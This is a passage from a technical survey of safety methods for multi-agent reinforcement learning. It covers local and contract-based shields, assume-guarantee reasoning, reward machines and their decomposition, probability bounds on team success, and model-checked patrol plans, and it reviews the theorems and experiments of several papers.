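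Melcer and colleagues prove that the local shields together enforce every rule the central shield enforces. If the central shield's safe actions split into independent masks and its state is never ambiguous, no other decentralised shield can allow more actions. At worst, the masks leave a single joint action in each situation, so the networks' outputs have no effect on what the agents do. In tests, agents with local shields performed about as well as agents with a central one. In a poster, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid worlds during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield.

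With this procedure, agents run without a central filter, but the designer must first compute a central shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on their grid maps. The procedure also requires every agent to observe the same safety-relevant facts.

### Promises made in order

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) synthesise a separate shield for each agent instead of a central one. For each agent, they reduce the model to the variables that the agent observes and synthesise the shield in that smaller model. An observation counts as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. If such a shield exists for every agent and the shields are compatible, the team is safe.

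Often no such shield exists. The main example is a line of cars in which each car sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Every second it brakes, coasts or accelerates, and the gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a halt, leaving it unable to control the gap in front.

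The solution is to let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. Brorholt and colleagues number the agents and prove a rule in which agent i's shield guarantees its local property φᵢ under the assumption

φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁

The proof for agent 1, the rearmost car in the line, requires no assumptions because no car is behind it. Its shield guarantees that it will not hit car 2. The proof that car 2 will not hit car 3 can rely on that guarantee, and so on up the line, so no guarantee depends on itself. This type of proof is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Once the shields are in place, the cars do not need to communicate.

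The corridor plan provides an ordered set of such promises. If B starts away from the doorway, it can promise to stay out of the doorway and the corridor until A is in the east room. B can keep that promise on its own, and A can rely on it while crossing.

Local shields take much less computation to synthesise than central ones. With three cars, one of them outside the agents' control, Brorholt and colleagues stopped synthesising a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. After they cut the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local one 3 seconds. A local shield for the original 200 metres took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

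Their second example is a chemical plant with ten storage tanks. Tank 9 must never run empty, but its outside supplier cannot always meet the demand on the tank, so its shield depends on the assumption that the tanks feeding it will not run empty either. The shields for those tanks depend on the same assumption about the tanks that feed them, back to three tanks whose shields need no assumption. Synthesising all the shields took less than a second.

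Brorholt and colleagues also use the dependencies between agents to order their training. Without shields, a car's experience depends on the cars ahead of it and behind it. The shields rule out a collision from behind, so each car depends only on the traffic ahead, and the cars can be trained from front to back. Each car then learns under the conditions it will later meet. This method does not apply if the dependencies form a loop.

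The ten-car test scored each team by the total of the gaps between its cars, with lower scores being better. Cars trained this way scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded cars acting at random. The best unshielded team, trained with the widely used algorithm MAPPO, scored 16,854 by driving very close together, which risked a crash. Most unshielded training runs did much worse, largely because of penalties for unsafe gaps.

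The main limitation is that people have to supply the promises, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. Some teams also have no suitable order for making them. Suppose four robots fill a ring of four cells and the safety rule requires all of them to keep moving. Each can advance only if the robot ahead advances at the same time, so no robot can make the first promise.

### Promises that depend on each other

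In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give each agent i a local promise φᵢ, a safety rule in LTL about facts assigned to that agent. A contract is the full set ⟨φ₁, …, φₙ⟩, and together the promises must imply the team's safety rule. The promises may depend on each other in a circle.

As with a central shield, software turns each promise into an automaton and combines the automata with the environment. A state of this contract product is

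x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ)

where s is the environment's state and qᵢ records how agent i's promise stands. The algorithm again removes states round by round, starting with W₀, the set of all product states:

W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = the states in Wₖ where every promise is intact and some choice of non-empty masks leads only to states in Wₖ

"Leads only to" covers every combination of actions the masks allow and every possible outcome of each combination. The final set is the greatest fixed point, the largest set of states that the masks can keep the team inside. A contract is certified if its promises imply the team's rule and the starting state is in this set.

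Circular promises can hold even when no robot does what it promised. If A promises to leave the corridor eventually provided that B does, and B promises the same about A, both promises hold while neither robot moves. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by allowing only safety promises, so that any breach happens at a definite move, and by checking all the promises together. No combination of allowed actions takes the team out of the fixed point, as a first breach would. For the ring, the algorithm finds masks that contain only "advance" and can certify all four promises at once.

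This argument is their first theorem and is proved by the same induction as for a central shield. A single joint action is already a choice of masks that each allow one action, so the fixed point is the same as a central shield's for the same promises. The only difference is that there is less freedom of choice within it.

Contracts can determine which masks the robots get, although the limit of four joint actions in the corridor still applies. Where several choices are safe, the software selects larger masks, so for adjacent robots it would pick the four-action choice without convoys. If a contract commits B to moving east whenever A is adjacent, the masks must be those in the table's last row, and A can follow B. These masks allow fewer joint actions but may be more useful.

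Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified contracts before training and use the team's reward to choose among them. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the software records their average reward. It then picks the next contract by balancing those with high recent reward against those it has rarely tried. Another of their theorems shows that switching is safe if it happens only between episodes and each episode starts in a state its contract covers. The theorem does not show that the selection settles on the best contract.

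The remaining theorem concerns reward. If some contract in the library allows the best safe policy, then the highest reward achievable under the library equals the highest achievable by any safe policy. This holds because every policy a contract allows is safe, so none can beat the best safe one. The difficulty is meeting the condition. One way is to use a contract whose masks leave each agent only its optimal action, but then the promises already contain the policy that the networks were supposed to learn.

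In the Pressure Plate environment, two "holder" agents open doors by standing on plates, and a "runner" has to pass through the doors to reach a goal. The safety rule is that, until someone reaches the goal, a runner in or beyond a door must have a route back. If the holders may leave at any time, a cautious mask has to keep the runner out of the doors. The certified contract lets the runner go through, because it requires each holder not to leave its plate before the goal is reached and requires the runner to follow the safety rule.

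The holders do not rely on the runner, so this contract isn't circular and an ordered proof could in principle handle it too. The contract also does not require a holder to step onto its plate, since a holder cannot abandon a plate it never reached. The agents have to learn that part of the task from rewards.

The search for contracts in the six test environments gave these results:

| Environment | What the safety rule requires | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
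| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car Platoon | every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | no train gets deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | the runner has a route back | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | unloaded robots make way for requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |

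In each environment, at most two of the retained contracts required more than the team's own rule, so there may have been few distinct promises to choose from. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract, which left no choice.

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants, running each three times for a million steps. Eight had no shield, including three that try to limit violations during learning, five had ordinary shields, and two were independent learners that used contracts. Where ordinary per-agent shields were possible, contracts raised rewards towards those of a centrally controlled, centrally shielded learner. The rewards are shown as learning curves, and three runs are too few to measure the size of the gain well.

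In Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, no per-agent shield could enforce the chosen rule while allowing each agent only actions that were safe whatever its teammates did. This comparison used that requirement for ordinary per-agent shields, and it is the same one that leaves one joint action in the corridor. None of the 15 variants is identified as the procedure of Melcer and colleagues, which adjusts the agents' masks to each other. A centrally shielded learner did train in Connector and RWARE, so that procedure would have had a central shield to divide among the agents there, provided they observed the same safety-relevant facts.

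The proofs also require a finite abstraction that is exact for the contract, whereas a central shield can use a coarser model. The search covered only promises with formulas of depth two or less, so it would miss a good contract that needs a deeper one. The product still contains the whole team's state, and none of the default test environments had more than three learning agents. Brorholt and colleagues handled nine cars because their method never builds that product.

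Other proposals give up part of the guarantee to gain flexibility. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* describes shields that merge and split as the situation changes. Brorholt and colleagues object that a closely related version looks ahead only a fixed number of steps, so it cannot guarantee safety indefinitely. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, describes shields that are trained without a given model or safety rule, and whose safety depends partly on what they have learned.

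### Agents that see different things

Adalat and colleagues also assume that each agent can work out its current mask from the active contract and its own observations. If B cannot see whether A is adjacent, B does not know when its promise to move east applies.

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) studies agents that have different observations and cannot communicate. In a small example with two agents and two actions, the agents must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 has to adapt to the state, which it cannot see, so this approach produces no shield. Fixing agent 2's action works because agent 1 can adapt.

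A method that picks masks separately for each state can choose wrongly and fail, so Melcer and colleagues express the choices for all states as one logical formula. They give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Their algorithm always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when a shield may exist.

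These masks depend only on the current observation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) adds memory. The designer writes a process, with branches and loops, that specifies which states may come next. Each agent's local shield tracks every situation consistent with its observations so far and allows only actions permitted in all of them.

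In their simplest case, two agents see nothing, so a mask without memory would have to be the same at every move, and no such mask is safe. But the starting position is known, so the designer can write down three successive safe positions that take both agents to their targets. The shield is effectively this plan, and each agent only has to count moves to follow it. An automatic check of the model found no chance of a collision or a shield failure, whatever the agents' policies.

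On random grids, Yang and Yoshida tested agents that chose at random among their allowed actions. Without shields, runs on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles ended in collision 73% of the time with two agents and 97% with three. With shields there were no collisions. These are the results for the more permissive of two shields, where sight is the number of cells an agent can see around it:

| Agents | Sight | Runs where the shield failed | Runs where all agents reached their targets |
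| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |

A shield fails when it can no longer offer an agent any action that is certain to be safe. A real robot would still have to do something then, and the guarantee would not cover that action, so the zero collisions have to be read together with the failures. The more cautious shield never failed, but it often forced agents to stay where they were. With two agents, at most 5.5% of its runs succeeded.

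### Teams where only some agents have shields

The proofs so far assume that every agent obeys its mask. If B has no mask, A's actions must be safe whatever B does. When B is adjacent, A's only safe action is to retreat, and A has none left if B follows it into a dead end.

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study partly shielded groups with a softer kind of shield. A logic program estimates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the policy π to

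π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy. Suppose a policy gives two actions equal probability, and they are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The shielded policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Unsafe actions become rarer but remain possible unless the program rates them as certainly unsafe.

Chatterji and Acar prove a correspondingly weaker guarantee. In expectation, though not at every step, each shielded agent is at least as safe, by its own shield's measure, as it would be without the shield. The logic program defines "safe", which in most of their experiments means cooperative.

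In one experiment, Chatterji and Acar had five agents play a public goods game. Each agent either keeps its money or pays it into a pool, which the game multiplies by a varying factor and divides equally. When the factor averages between 1 and 5, the group gains if everyone pays, but each agent gains more by keeping its money. The researchers gave a shield that made agents always pay to anywhere from zero to five of them. For most average factors between 1 and 5, groups with more shielded agents cooperated more and earned more.

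Some of that increase is automatic, because every shielded agent cooperates by design. Better evidence of influence comes from comparing groups with the same number of shielded agents but different training. In some groups the agents learned separately, in others they shared the network that estimates future reward, and in the rest they also shared the network that chooses actions. The groups that shared both networks cooperated at least as much as the others, and cooperated more than the others when the factor averaged 0.5, so that paying in loses money for the whole group. Chatterji and Acar conclude that shared learning can make unshielded agents cooperate even when this lowers their own reward.

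The second test was a grid game where agents could gather plants alone or hunt stags together for a larger reward, with a penalty for hunting alone. Groups of five caught more stags when more of their agents were shielded. With full sharing, two shielded agents were enough for a group to do much better than groups that shared less. Fully shared groups without shields performed worst of all. Fully shared groups with shields also received the most penalties for hunting alone, so their agents had learned to try to hunt together but did not always coordinate.

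Much of this influence comes from the shared network, because training a shielded agent adjusts the same weights that an unshielded agent uses to choose its actions. Robots from different manufacturers would usually have separate networks, so training one would not affect another in this way. Even with a shared network, no theorem limits what the unshielded agents do, because the proof compares each shielded agent only with its own unshielded policy.

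## Proofs about team plans written into the reward

Shields and contracts restrict what agents can do. A planner can instead leave every action available and reward the agents for progress through the plan. The proofs about these systems concern which behaviour earns the most reward and how the success of individual agents contributes to the success of the team. None of them rules out collisions while the agents are still learning.

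### A bonus for following the plan

Grzes and Kudenko gave a single agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) per move, where the potential Φ rises with each completed plan step. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to teams. The plans are written in STRIPS, a standard notation for actions with preconditions and effects. They compared joint plans, in which one planner orders the steps of all the agents, with individual plans, in which each agent's planner works as if that agent were alone.

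Under the joint plan, both robots receive a bonus when A crosses the corridor and then another when B crosses. Under individual plans, each robot's plan would be to enter the corridor and continue to the far room. Both would then earn a bonus for entering at the same time, and whichever backed out would lose it. Devlin and Kudenko found that joint and individual plans both improved learning compared with no bonus, but that individual plans gave limited guidance where they conflicted.

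An earlier paper by Devlin and Kudenko, *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), contains the main theorem. It concerns Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies, one per agent, where no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In the corridor, both orders of crossing can be equilibria. If B waits, A does best to go, and if A waits, B does best to go. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based bonuses leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over T moves:

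Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, and in episodes that end, the designer can remove it by giving final states a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on what any agent does. Each agent's total reward shifts by a constant, so its best response to the others stays the same. The argument also holds if each agent has its own potential.

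So, as with a single learner, the plan can guide a team but doesn't force the agents to follow it. If "B first" was an equilibrium before the bonus was added, it still is. The bonus can affect which equilibrium the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it is equivalent to starting the Q-table from different values, and in their experiments it sometimes changed the joint policy the agents settled on. No theorem guarantees that they settle on the joint policy in the plan.

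### A machine that pays for the right order

Reward machines make the order part of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced them in 2018 for single agents, and Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted them to teams. They define a reward machine as

R = ⟨U, u_I, Σ, δ, σ⟩

U is a finite set of states that represent stages of the task, and u_I is the initial state. Σ is a set of events. The function δ(u, e) gives the next state when event e occurs in state u, and σ(u, u′) gives the reward for moving from u to u′. In this version, the reward is 1 for entering a final state and 0 otherwise. A labelling function determines which events the machine receives, based on the state of the environment and the machine's current state.

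A machine for the corridor plan needs three events: a (A is in the east room), e (B is in the corridor) and b (B is in the west room).

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u₀: A not yet across | a | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: A not yet across | e | uₓ: order broken | 0 |
| u₁: A across | b | u₂: finished | 1 |

Leaving out e is an easy mistake. Without e, B could cross first and stand in the west room. The machine would stay in u₀ until A arrived, move to u₁, receive the report that B was in the west room, and give the full reward for the wrong order.

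The agents' policies depend on the machine's state as well as on their surroundings, so B can learn to stay in its room during u₀ and leave it during u₁. The learning algorithm keeps a separate Q-table for each machine state. After every move, it computes what the machine would have done in each of its other states and updates those tables too.

This machine gives no reward for "B first", so unlike the plan-based bonus, it changes which policies are optimal. But B can still enter the corridor early and lose the episode's reward, whereas a shield would stop it from entering.

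### Dividing the machine among the team

One learner for the whole team would have to consider every joint action, so Neary and colleagues divide the machine into local ones. The designer gives each agent i a set Σᵢ of events that it can observe. To build the agent's local machine, called the projection onto Σᵢ, they merge any two states joined by an event outside Σᵢ. If one event would then lead from a merged state to two different states, they merge those two as well. A merged state is final if it contains a final state of the original machine.

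If A observes only a, then u₀ merges with uₓ, and u₁ with u₂. A's local task becomes "get to the east room". If B observes all three events, its machine is the same as the team's, and its task is to stay out of the corridor until A has crossed and then cross.

To check that the local tasks add up to the team's task, Neary and colleagues combine the local machines into one. A shared event moves either every machine that includes it or none of them, and any other event moves only one machine. They test whether the combined machine is bisimilar to the team's original machine, meaning that each can match every transition of the other and that both reach final states together. If so, a sequence of events completes the team's task if and only if the part that each agent observes completes its local task. A standard algorithm performs the test in time proportional to the number of events times the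 number of states in the two machines, although the combined machine can become large as the team grows.

Suppose the designer leaves event a out of B's events. States u₀ and u₁ then merge in B's machine, so B's arrival in the west room counts at any time. The combination now accepts b before a, which the team's machine does not, so the test fails. The designer can give B the missing event and test again. The test thus identifies information that the agents have to share.

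The printed theorem also includes the claim that every local machine returns 0 in all other cases. This is too strong, because A's machine is complete as soon as A is across, whatever B does later. The error doesn't affect the rest of the paper, which relies only on the "if and only if".

Extending the result from events to a real environment requires two more conditions. Together, the local labelling functions must output exactly the events that the team's labelling function would, with at most one event per agent at each move. The agents must also synchronise on shared events, so B's machine may advance on A's arrival only after B has checked with A. Unlike a central filter, this synchronisation requires communication only when a shared event may have occurred.

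### From individual success to team success

Because the machine pays 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted reward is the probability of completing it. Let V be this probability for a team of N agents and Vᵢ the probability that agent i completes its local task. Neary and colleagues prove that

max{ 0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1) } ≤ V ≤ min{ V₁, …, V_N }

The team fails exactly when at least one agent fails. Its probability of failure is therefore at least that of the least reliable agent and at most the sum of the agents' failure probabilities.

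For three agents that each succeed with probability 0.95, the lower bound is 2.85 − 2 = 0.85 and the upper bound is 0.95. The team's success is 0.85 if no two agents ever fail in the same run, and 0.95 if they always fail together. If the failures were independent it would be about 0.857, close to the worst case. The lower bound falls quickly as the team grows:

| Agents, each with success 0.95 | Lower bound | If failures are independent | Upper bound |
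| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.857 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |

To guarantee 0.95 for a team of 20 from these bounds alone, a designer would need each agent to succeed with probability 0.9975.

The theorem's individual probabilities are for agents acting together under the joint policy, but Neary and colleagues train each agent alone, in an environment without its teammates. Whenever a shared event could occur, the training program confirms it with a fixed probability (0.3 in their experiments), so the simulated teammates always do their part eventually. Real teammates may not, and for that reason alone an agent's success rate can be higher in training than in the team.

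Training alone also hides any physical interference. Neary and colleagues assume that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and action:

p(s′ | s, a) = p₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × p_N(s_N′ | s_N, a_N)

The corridor breaks this assumption because the robots block each other. Suppose each robot trains alone, and B has a discount factor below 1, so it gets more reward for finishing sooner. B's best policy is then to wait in the doorway, as close to the corridor as the machine allows. A never learns that its exit may be blocked. Each robot succeeds every time in training, but together they always fail, because A cannot leave cell 6 and B never receives the signal that A has arrived. The theorem still holds, since both individual probabilities are zero under the joint policy. But anyone who put the success rates from training into the formula would wrongly conclude that the team was certain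 to succeed.

### Three grid worlds in 2021

The experiments of Neary and colleagues used Q-tables on 10 × 10 grids, where an agent had a 2% chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell when it tried to move. They matter more to the history of the method than as evidence about deep networks. In two of the three tasks, teams of two or ten agents had to meet at one location and then go to separate goals. In the third, agent 1 pressed a yellow button that opened the way for agent 2, who pressed a green button that opened the way for agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 then stood on a red button together so that agent 1 could reach the goal. Agent 1's local machine only required it to press yellow, wait for red, and go to the goal.

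With two agents, the team with local machines learned the task more than ten times faster than a central learner using the whole machine. Hierarchical learners, which choose among subtasks and learn how to perform each one, did slightly better still. The central learner was tested only with two agents, since a table for three would have needed about two billion values. With ten agents, only the team with local machines learned the task in the time allowed. In the button task, the team with local machines finished in about 20 fewer steps than the hierarchical learners, probably because the options given to those learners excluded the best routes.

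### Deriving the machine from a goal

Neary and colleagues wrote their team machines by hand. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generate them from a goal and an abstraction. The abstraction is a planning model in which all agents act at once, with a record of which states each agent can tell apart. The goal is a formula in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for statements about what a group of agents can bring about. For the corridor it could be

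⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ ¬(both in corridor) U (A in east room ∧ B in west room)

This means that A and B together have a strategy that gets both across and never puts them in the corridor at the same time before then. The method accepts goals about the next state, goals to reach while maintaining a condition, and conditions to maintain forever. Every goal must concern the whole team, and the method cannot express tasks such as visiting a room repeatedly.

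The program MCMAS searches the abstraction for a strategy in which each agent acts the same way in any two states it cannot tell apart. Since the abstraction is deterministic and the whole team follows the strategy, the strategy produces a single path of abstract states, which is essentially a sequential plan. Each state on the path becomes a state of the machine, and the facts that change at each step become the events. An extra error state catches violations of the maintained condition. Merging the states that an agent cannot tell apart gives that agent's local machine.

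Varricchione and colleagues prove that the team's machine and the combined local machines give the same reward at every step, for any sequence of events that the strategy can produce. The designer therefore does not need the bisimilarity test. The result is narrower than the one from 2021, which covers every sequence, including those in which agents depart from the plan. The same bounds on team success follow. Varricchione and colleagues state them for any joint policy, but the proof relies on the equality of rewards, so the bounds are best supported for teams whose events follow the strategy.

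They also give bounds for conditions that must always hold. The team's probability of a violation lies between the largest of the agents' individual probabilities and their sum. These bounds are looser than necessary because the method assumes that every agent notices any violation. All the local machines therefore enter their error states together, and each agent's probability of failure equals the team's.

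Both sets of bounds compare two ways of scoring one joint policy, regardless of how the agents learned it. They therefore do not establish that separate and joint training lead to the same probability of completing the task, although they are presented as doing so.

The user has to supply what Varricchione and colleagues call a safe abstraction. Each step in the abstract model must have a joint policy that eventually carries it out from every real state matching the step's starting facts. B standing in the doorway does not violate this, because a joint policy can include B moving aside. But if A and B train separately, neither is rewarded for learning that B should move. The definition also restricts only where the joint policy ends up, not what happens on the way.

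In the button task and the ten-agent meeting task, the generated machines worked about as well as the hand-written ones. A team of 25 also learned to meet, but MCMAS needed 23 hours to find the strategy. Another test used deep networks in WaterWorld, a continuous space where two pursuers had to catch moving targets in a set order and then catch the last one together. Pursuers trained separately with local machines learned both versions of the task, but a centrally trained pair without a machine never completed either. Because the teams differed in both how they trained and whether they had machines, the test does not isolate the benefit of either. The results with machines also varied widely, with the 25th and 75th percentiles about 1,000 steps from the median in the harder version.

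### One plan or all of them

A reward machine built from one sequential plan rewards only one order of steps. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) compared this with a machine built from one partial-order plan and a machine built from all the partial-order plans that reach the goal, which they call maximally permissive. In their main example, a single agent has to build a bridge by combining either wood and iron in a factory or wood and grass in a toolshed, and it can collect the two materials in either order. A sequential plan fixes the materials and their order, a partial-order plan fixes only the materials, and the maximally permissive machine accepts any of the four sequences.

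Suppose each move earns a reward of −1 until the machine reaches its final state. Any behaviour that completes a sequential plan also completes a partial-order plan that allows that sequence, and earns the same total reward. The best policy for the partial-order plan is therefore at least as good as the best policy for the sequential plan, since the agent could keep the old policy. The same argument applies when a single partial-order plan is replaced by the set of all partial-order plans. The first comparison requires the sequential plan to be one of the orderings of the partial-order plan. If iron is far away, a sequential plan for a grass bridge may well earn more reward than a partial-order plan for an iron one.

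Varricchione and colleagues also prove that the best policy under a maximally permissive machine reaches the goal in the fewest possible moves if the planning model is adequate for the goal. The model is adequate if some fastest route passes through the facts of one of the plans in the right order. If the model omitted grass, the agent could never learn that the grass bridge was quicker.

They tested the three kinds of machine on building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. Each task had ten maps of 41 × 41 cells, and each agent trained for ten million steps. The maximally permissive machine led to the highest rewards in all three tasks, followed by partial-order plans and then sequential plans. On one gold-or-gem map, the agent with the permissive machine went for the gem and took 60 steps, as did an agent given only the gem plan. An agent whose plan was to reach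 the gold by a grass bridge took 63 steps, and one whose plan required an iron bridge never learned to finish. The published curves pool all the single plans of each kind, good and bad, so they show that the permissive machine beats a typical plan but not that it beats the best one.

The permissive agents learned more slowly in every task, particularly in the gold-or-gem task, because they had more options to explore. Building the machine can also take a lot of computation, since the number of partial-order plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the model. The agent also becomes harder to predict, because a sequential plan sets which step comes next, whereas seven different sequences earn the reward in the gold-or-gem task.

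Unpredictability in a team affects the agents as well as the people watching them. If a corridor machine accepted either order, A and B could each learn separately to go first. In their later paper on teams, Varricchione and colleagues observe that agents with several acceptable strategies would have to agree on one, for example by communicating. They leave this to future work, and each of their team machines encodes one strategy. The theorem about looser plans compares the best available policies, but agents trained separately may learn parts of different best policies.

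### Learning which division works

A team's machine can often be divided in several valid ways, and the bisimilarity test does not rank them. Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, point out that a valid division may be slow or impossible to carry out. In their example, two of three robots must meet at a headquarters, and then the team must visit a red and a yellow station. Part of the map can hold only one robot at a time, which the designer does not know when writing the machine.

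Their method, LOTaD, generates ten valid divisions, preferring those that give each agent few events and roughly equal shares. At the start of each training episode it picks one, favouring divisions that have recently earned high reward and those it has rarely tried, much as Adalat and colleagues choose among contracts. All the agents share one network, which takes the chosen division as an input, so what a robot learns about reaching the headquarters under one division carries over to the others.

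Shah and colleagues also address the doorway problem, in which a robot finishes its own task and then gets in the way. Suppose robot 3 has to visit the yellow station and robot 2 the red one, and both stations are in the restricted area. Once robot 3 reaches the yellow station, it has nothing more to gain, so it may stay there and keep robot 2 out. LOTaD trains the agents together, lets each of them see the state of the team's machine as well as its own, and adds a small reward when the whole team finishes. Without the information about the team's machine, the robots mostly failed at the repair task, and agents in a narrow kitchen based on the game Overcooked learned more slowly and less reliably. Removing that information made no significant difference in the environments where agents could not obstruct each other.

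LOTaD outperformed both a fixed division and no division in all five environments, with five training runs each. Its curves show the best reward among the ten divisions at each point, which somewhat overstates its performance. The remedy for obstruction also changes the reward and the inputs, and there is no proof that it always works. The logical guarantee is still that if every robot completes its local task, the team has completed its task.

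### New tasks without retraining

In all these systems the agents train for one task. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, aim for teams that can carry out new tasks by recombining policies they have already learned. Each agent has its own task in LTL, and additional operators specify how the agents depend on each other. "α Req β" requires β to happen before α first does. "Sync" requires a given number of agents to satisfy a condition at the same moment, and "Async" allows them to do so at different times. The corridor plan could include

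(B in corridor) Req (A in east room) ∧ ¬Sync[{A, B}, in corridor, 2]

The first part keeps B out until A is across, and the second forbids the robots from being in the corridor together. As defined in the paper, Req also requires β to happen at some point, a progress requirement that is absent from the version of "until" that a shield can enforce.

These operators translate into ordinary LTL, but an automaton for the whole specification could grow exponentially with the number of agents. Guo and colleagues avoid building it by breaking each part of the specification into sequences of subtasks, each with a condition to reach and a condition to avoid. A central planner grows a search tree whose nodes record how far every part has progressed. It repeatedly picks a node at random and tries to extend it with subtasks that are compatible with each other, until a path completes every part. Each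 agent then carries out its share with a learned policy that takes the current subtask as input.

Guo and colleagues prove that the planner is sound, meaning it returns only plans that satisfy the specification. They also prove that it is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a suitable plan exists, the chance of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues. In navigation tests, they report much better results than earlier methods on specifications the agents had not seen in training. Both theorems are about the planner, though, and the conditions to avoid are instructions to a learned network, which follows them with some degree of reliability.

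Applying these theorems to a working team therefore requires showing separately that the learned policies complete their local tasks with their real teammates present. For Q-tables, the learning algorithm for reward machines partly meets this requirement, because it converges to an optimal policy if training goes on long enough. But even an optimal policy may fail in an unreliable environment, and a deep network has no comparable guarantee of becoming optimal. The success probabilities in the bounds must come from a verified model or from tests of the finished policies.

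## Probability bounds from verified models and tested policies

A designer can support a claim such as "the team succeeds with probability at least 0.9" by writing an abstract probabilistic model, computing the chance of success in it, and restricting the learned agents to behaviour that the model covers. The computed probability is only as accurate as the numbers in the model. Alternatively, the designer can train the policies, measure how often each one completes its plan step, and combine the measurements, but the result applies only under the conditions of the test.

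### A verified plan for two robots

*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) extends a single-agent method by Mason and colleagues to teams. In the paper's example, two simulated robots patrol six rooms of a nuclear power plant. They have to visit every room three times without draining their batteries, and one room is radioactive enough to damage a robot that stays too long.

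The designer first writes an abstract Markov decision process. Its states record which room each robot is in and how many times the team has visited each room, counting up to three. Its actions are moves between rooms. The model leaves out travel time and movement within rooms, and assumes that each move uses as much battery as the longest route. Each trip through the radioactive room adds a risk of damage of 0.03 for entering and leaving by hallway A, 0.07 for doing so by hallway D, and 0.04 for passing from one hallway to the other.

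A program called PRISM then checks the model. PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, which examines every state of a model to compute the probability of an event or the expected total of a cost. Riley and colleagues write their requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic with probabilities. For example,

P≥0.8 [ F finished ]

means that the team eventually finishes the patrol with probability at least 0.8. The other requirements are that the batteries stay above 0.35 and that the total risk of damage is at most 0.20. PRISM searches for an abstract policy, in effect a plan, that meets all three while keeping battery use and risk low. If there is none, the designer may have to change the requirements.

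Finally, the abstract policy restricts the learners. In the experiment, it gave each robot two rooms of its own and left two for them to share. Each robot then used Q-learning to choose among the moves the policy allowed.

The restricted robots never exceeded the risk limit during 200 training episodes. They met the battery limit only after a short period of learning, which suggests that the restriction alone did not enforce it. Unrestricted robots took more than 150 episodes to complete the patrol consistently. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk but broke the battery limit.

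Riley and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the abstract model and may not hold if it fails to capture the problem. For instance, the risk figures are inputs to the model, and three trips at 0.04 each add up to 0.12, which is within the limit. If the radiation does twice the assumed damage, the real total is 0.24, but PRISM will still compute 0.12. The published excerpt of the model also assumes that every move between rooms succeeds. If the rest of the model does too, a fixed abstract policy finishes the patrol with a probability of either 1 or 0, and the 0.8 requirement does not cover jammed doors or failed motors.

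A later thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022), adds a way to reuse earlier learning when the first model turns out to be inaccurate and a way to adapt the constraints when the environment changes. Both help a team recover from a wrong model, but a probability computed from that model still does not apply.

### Proving that an abstraction preserves probabilities

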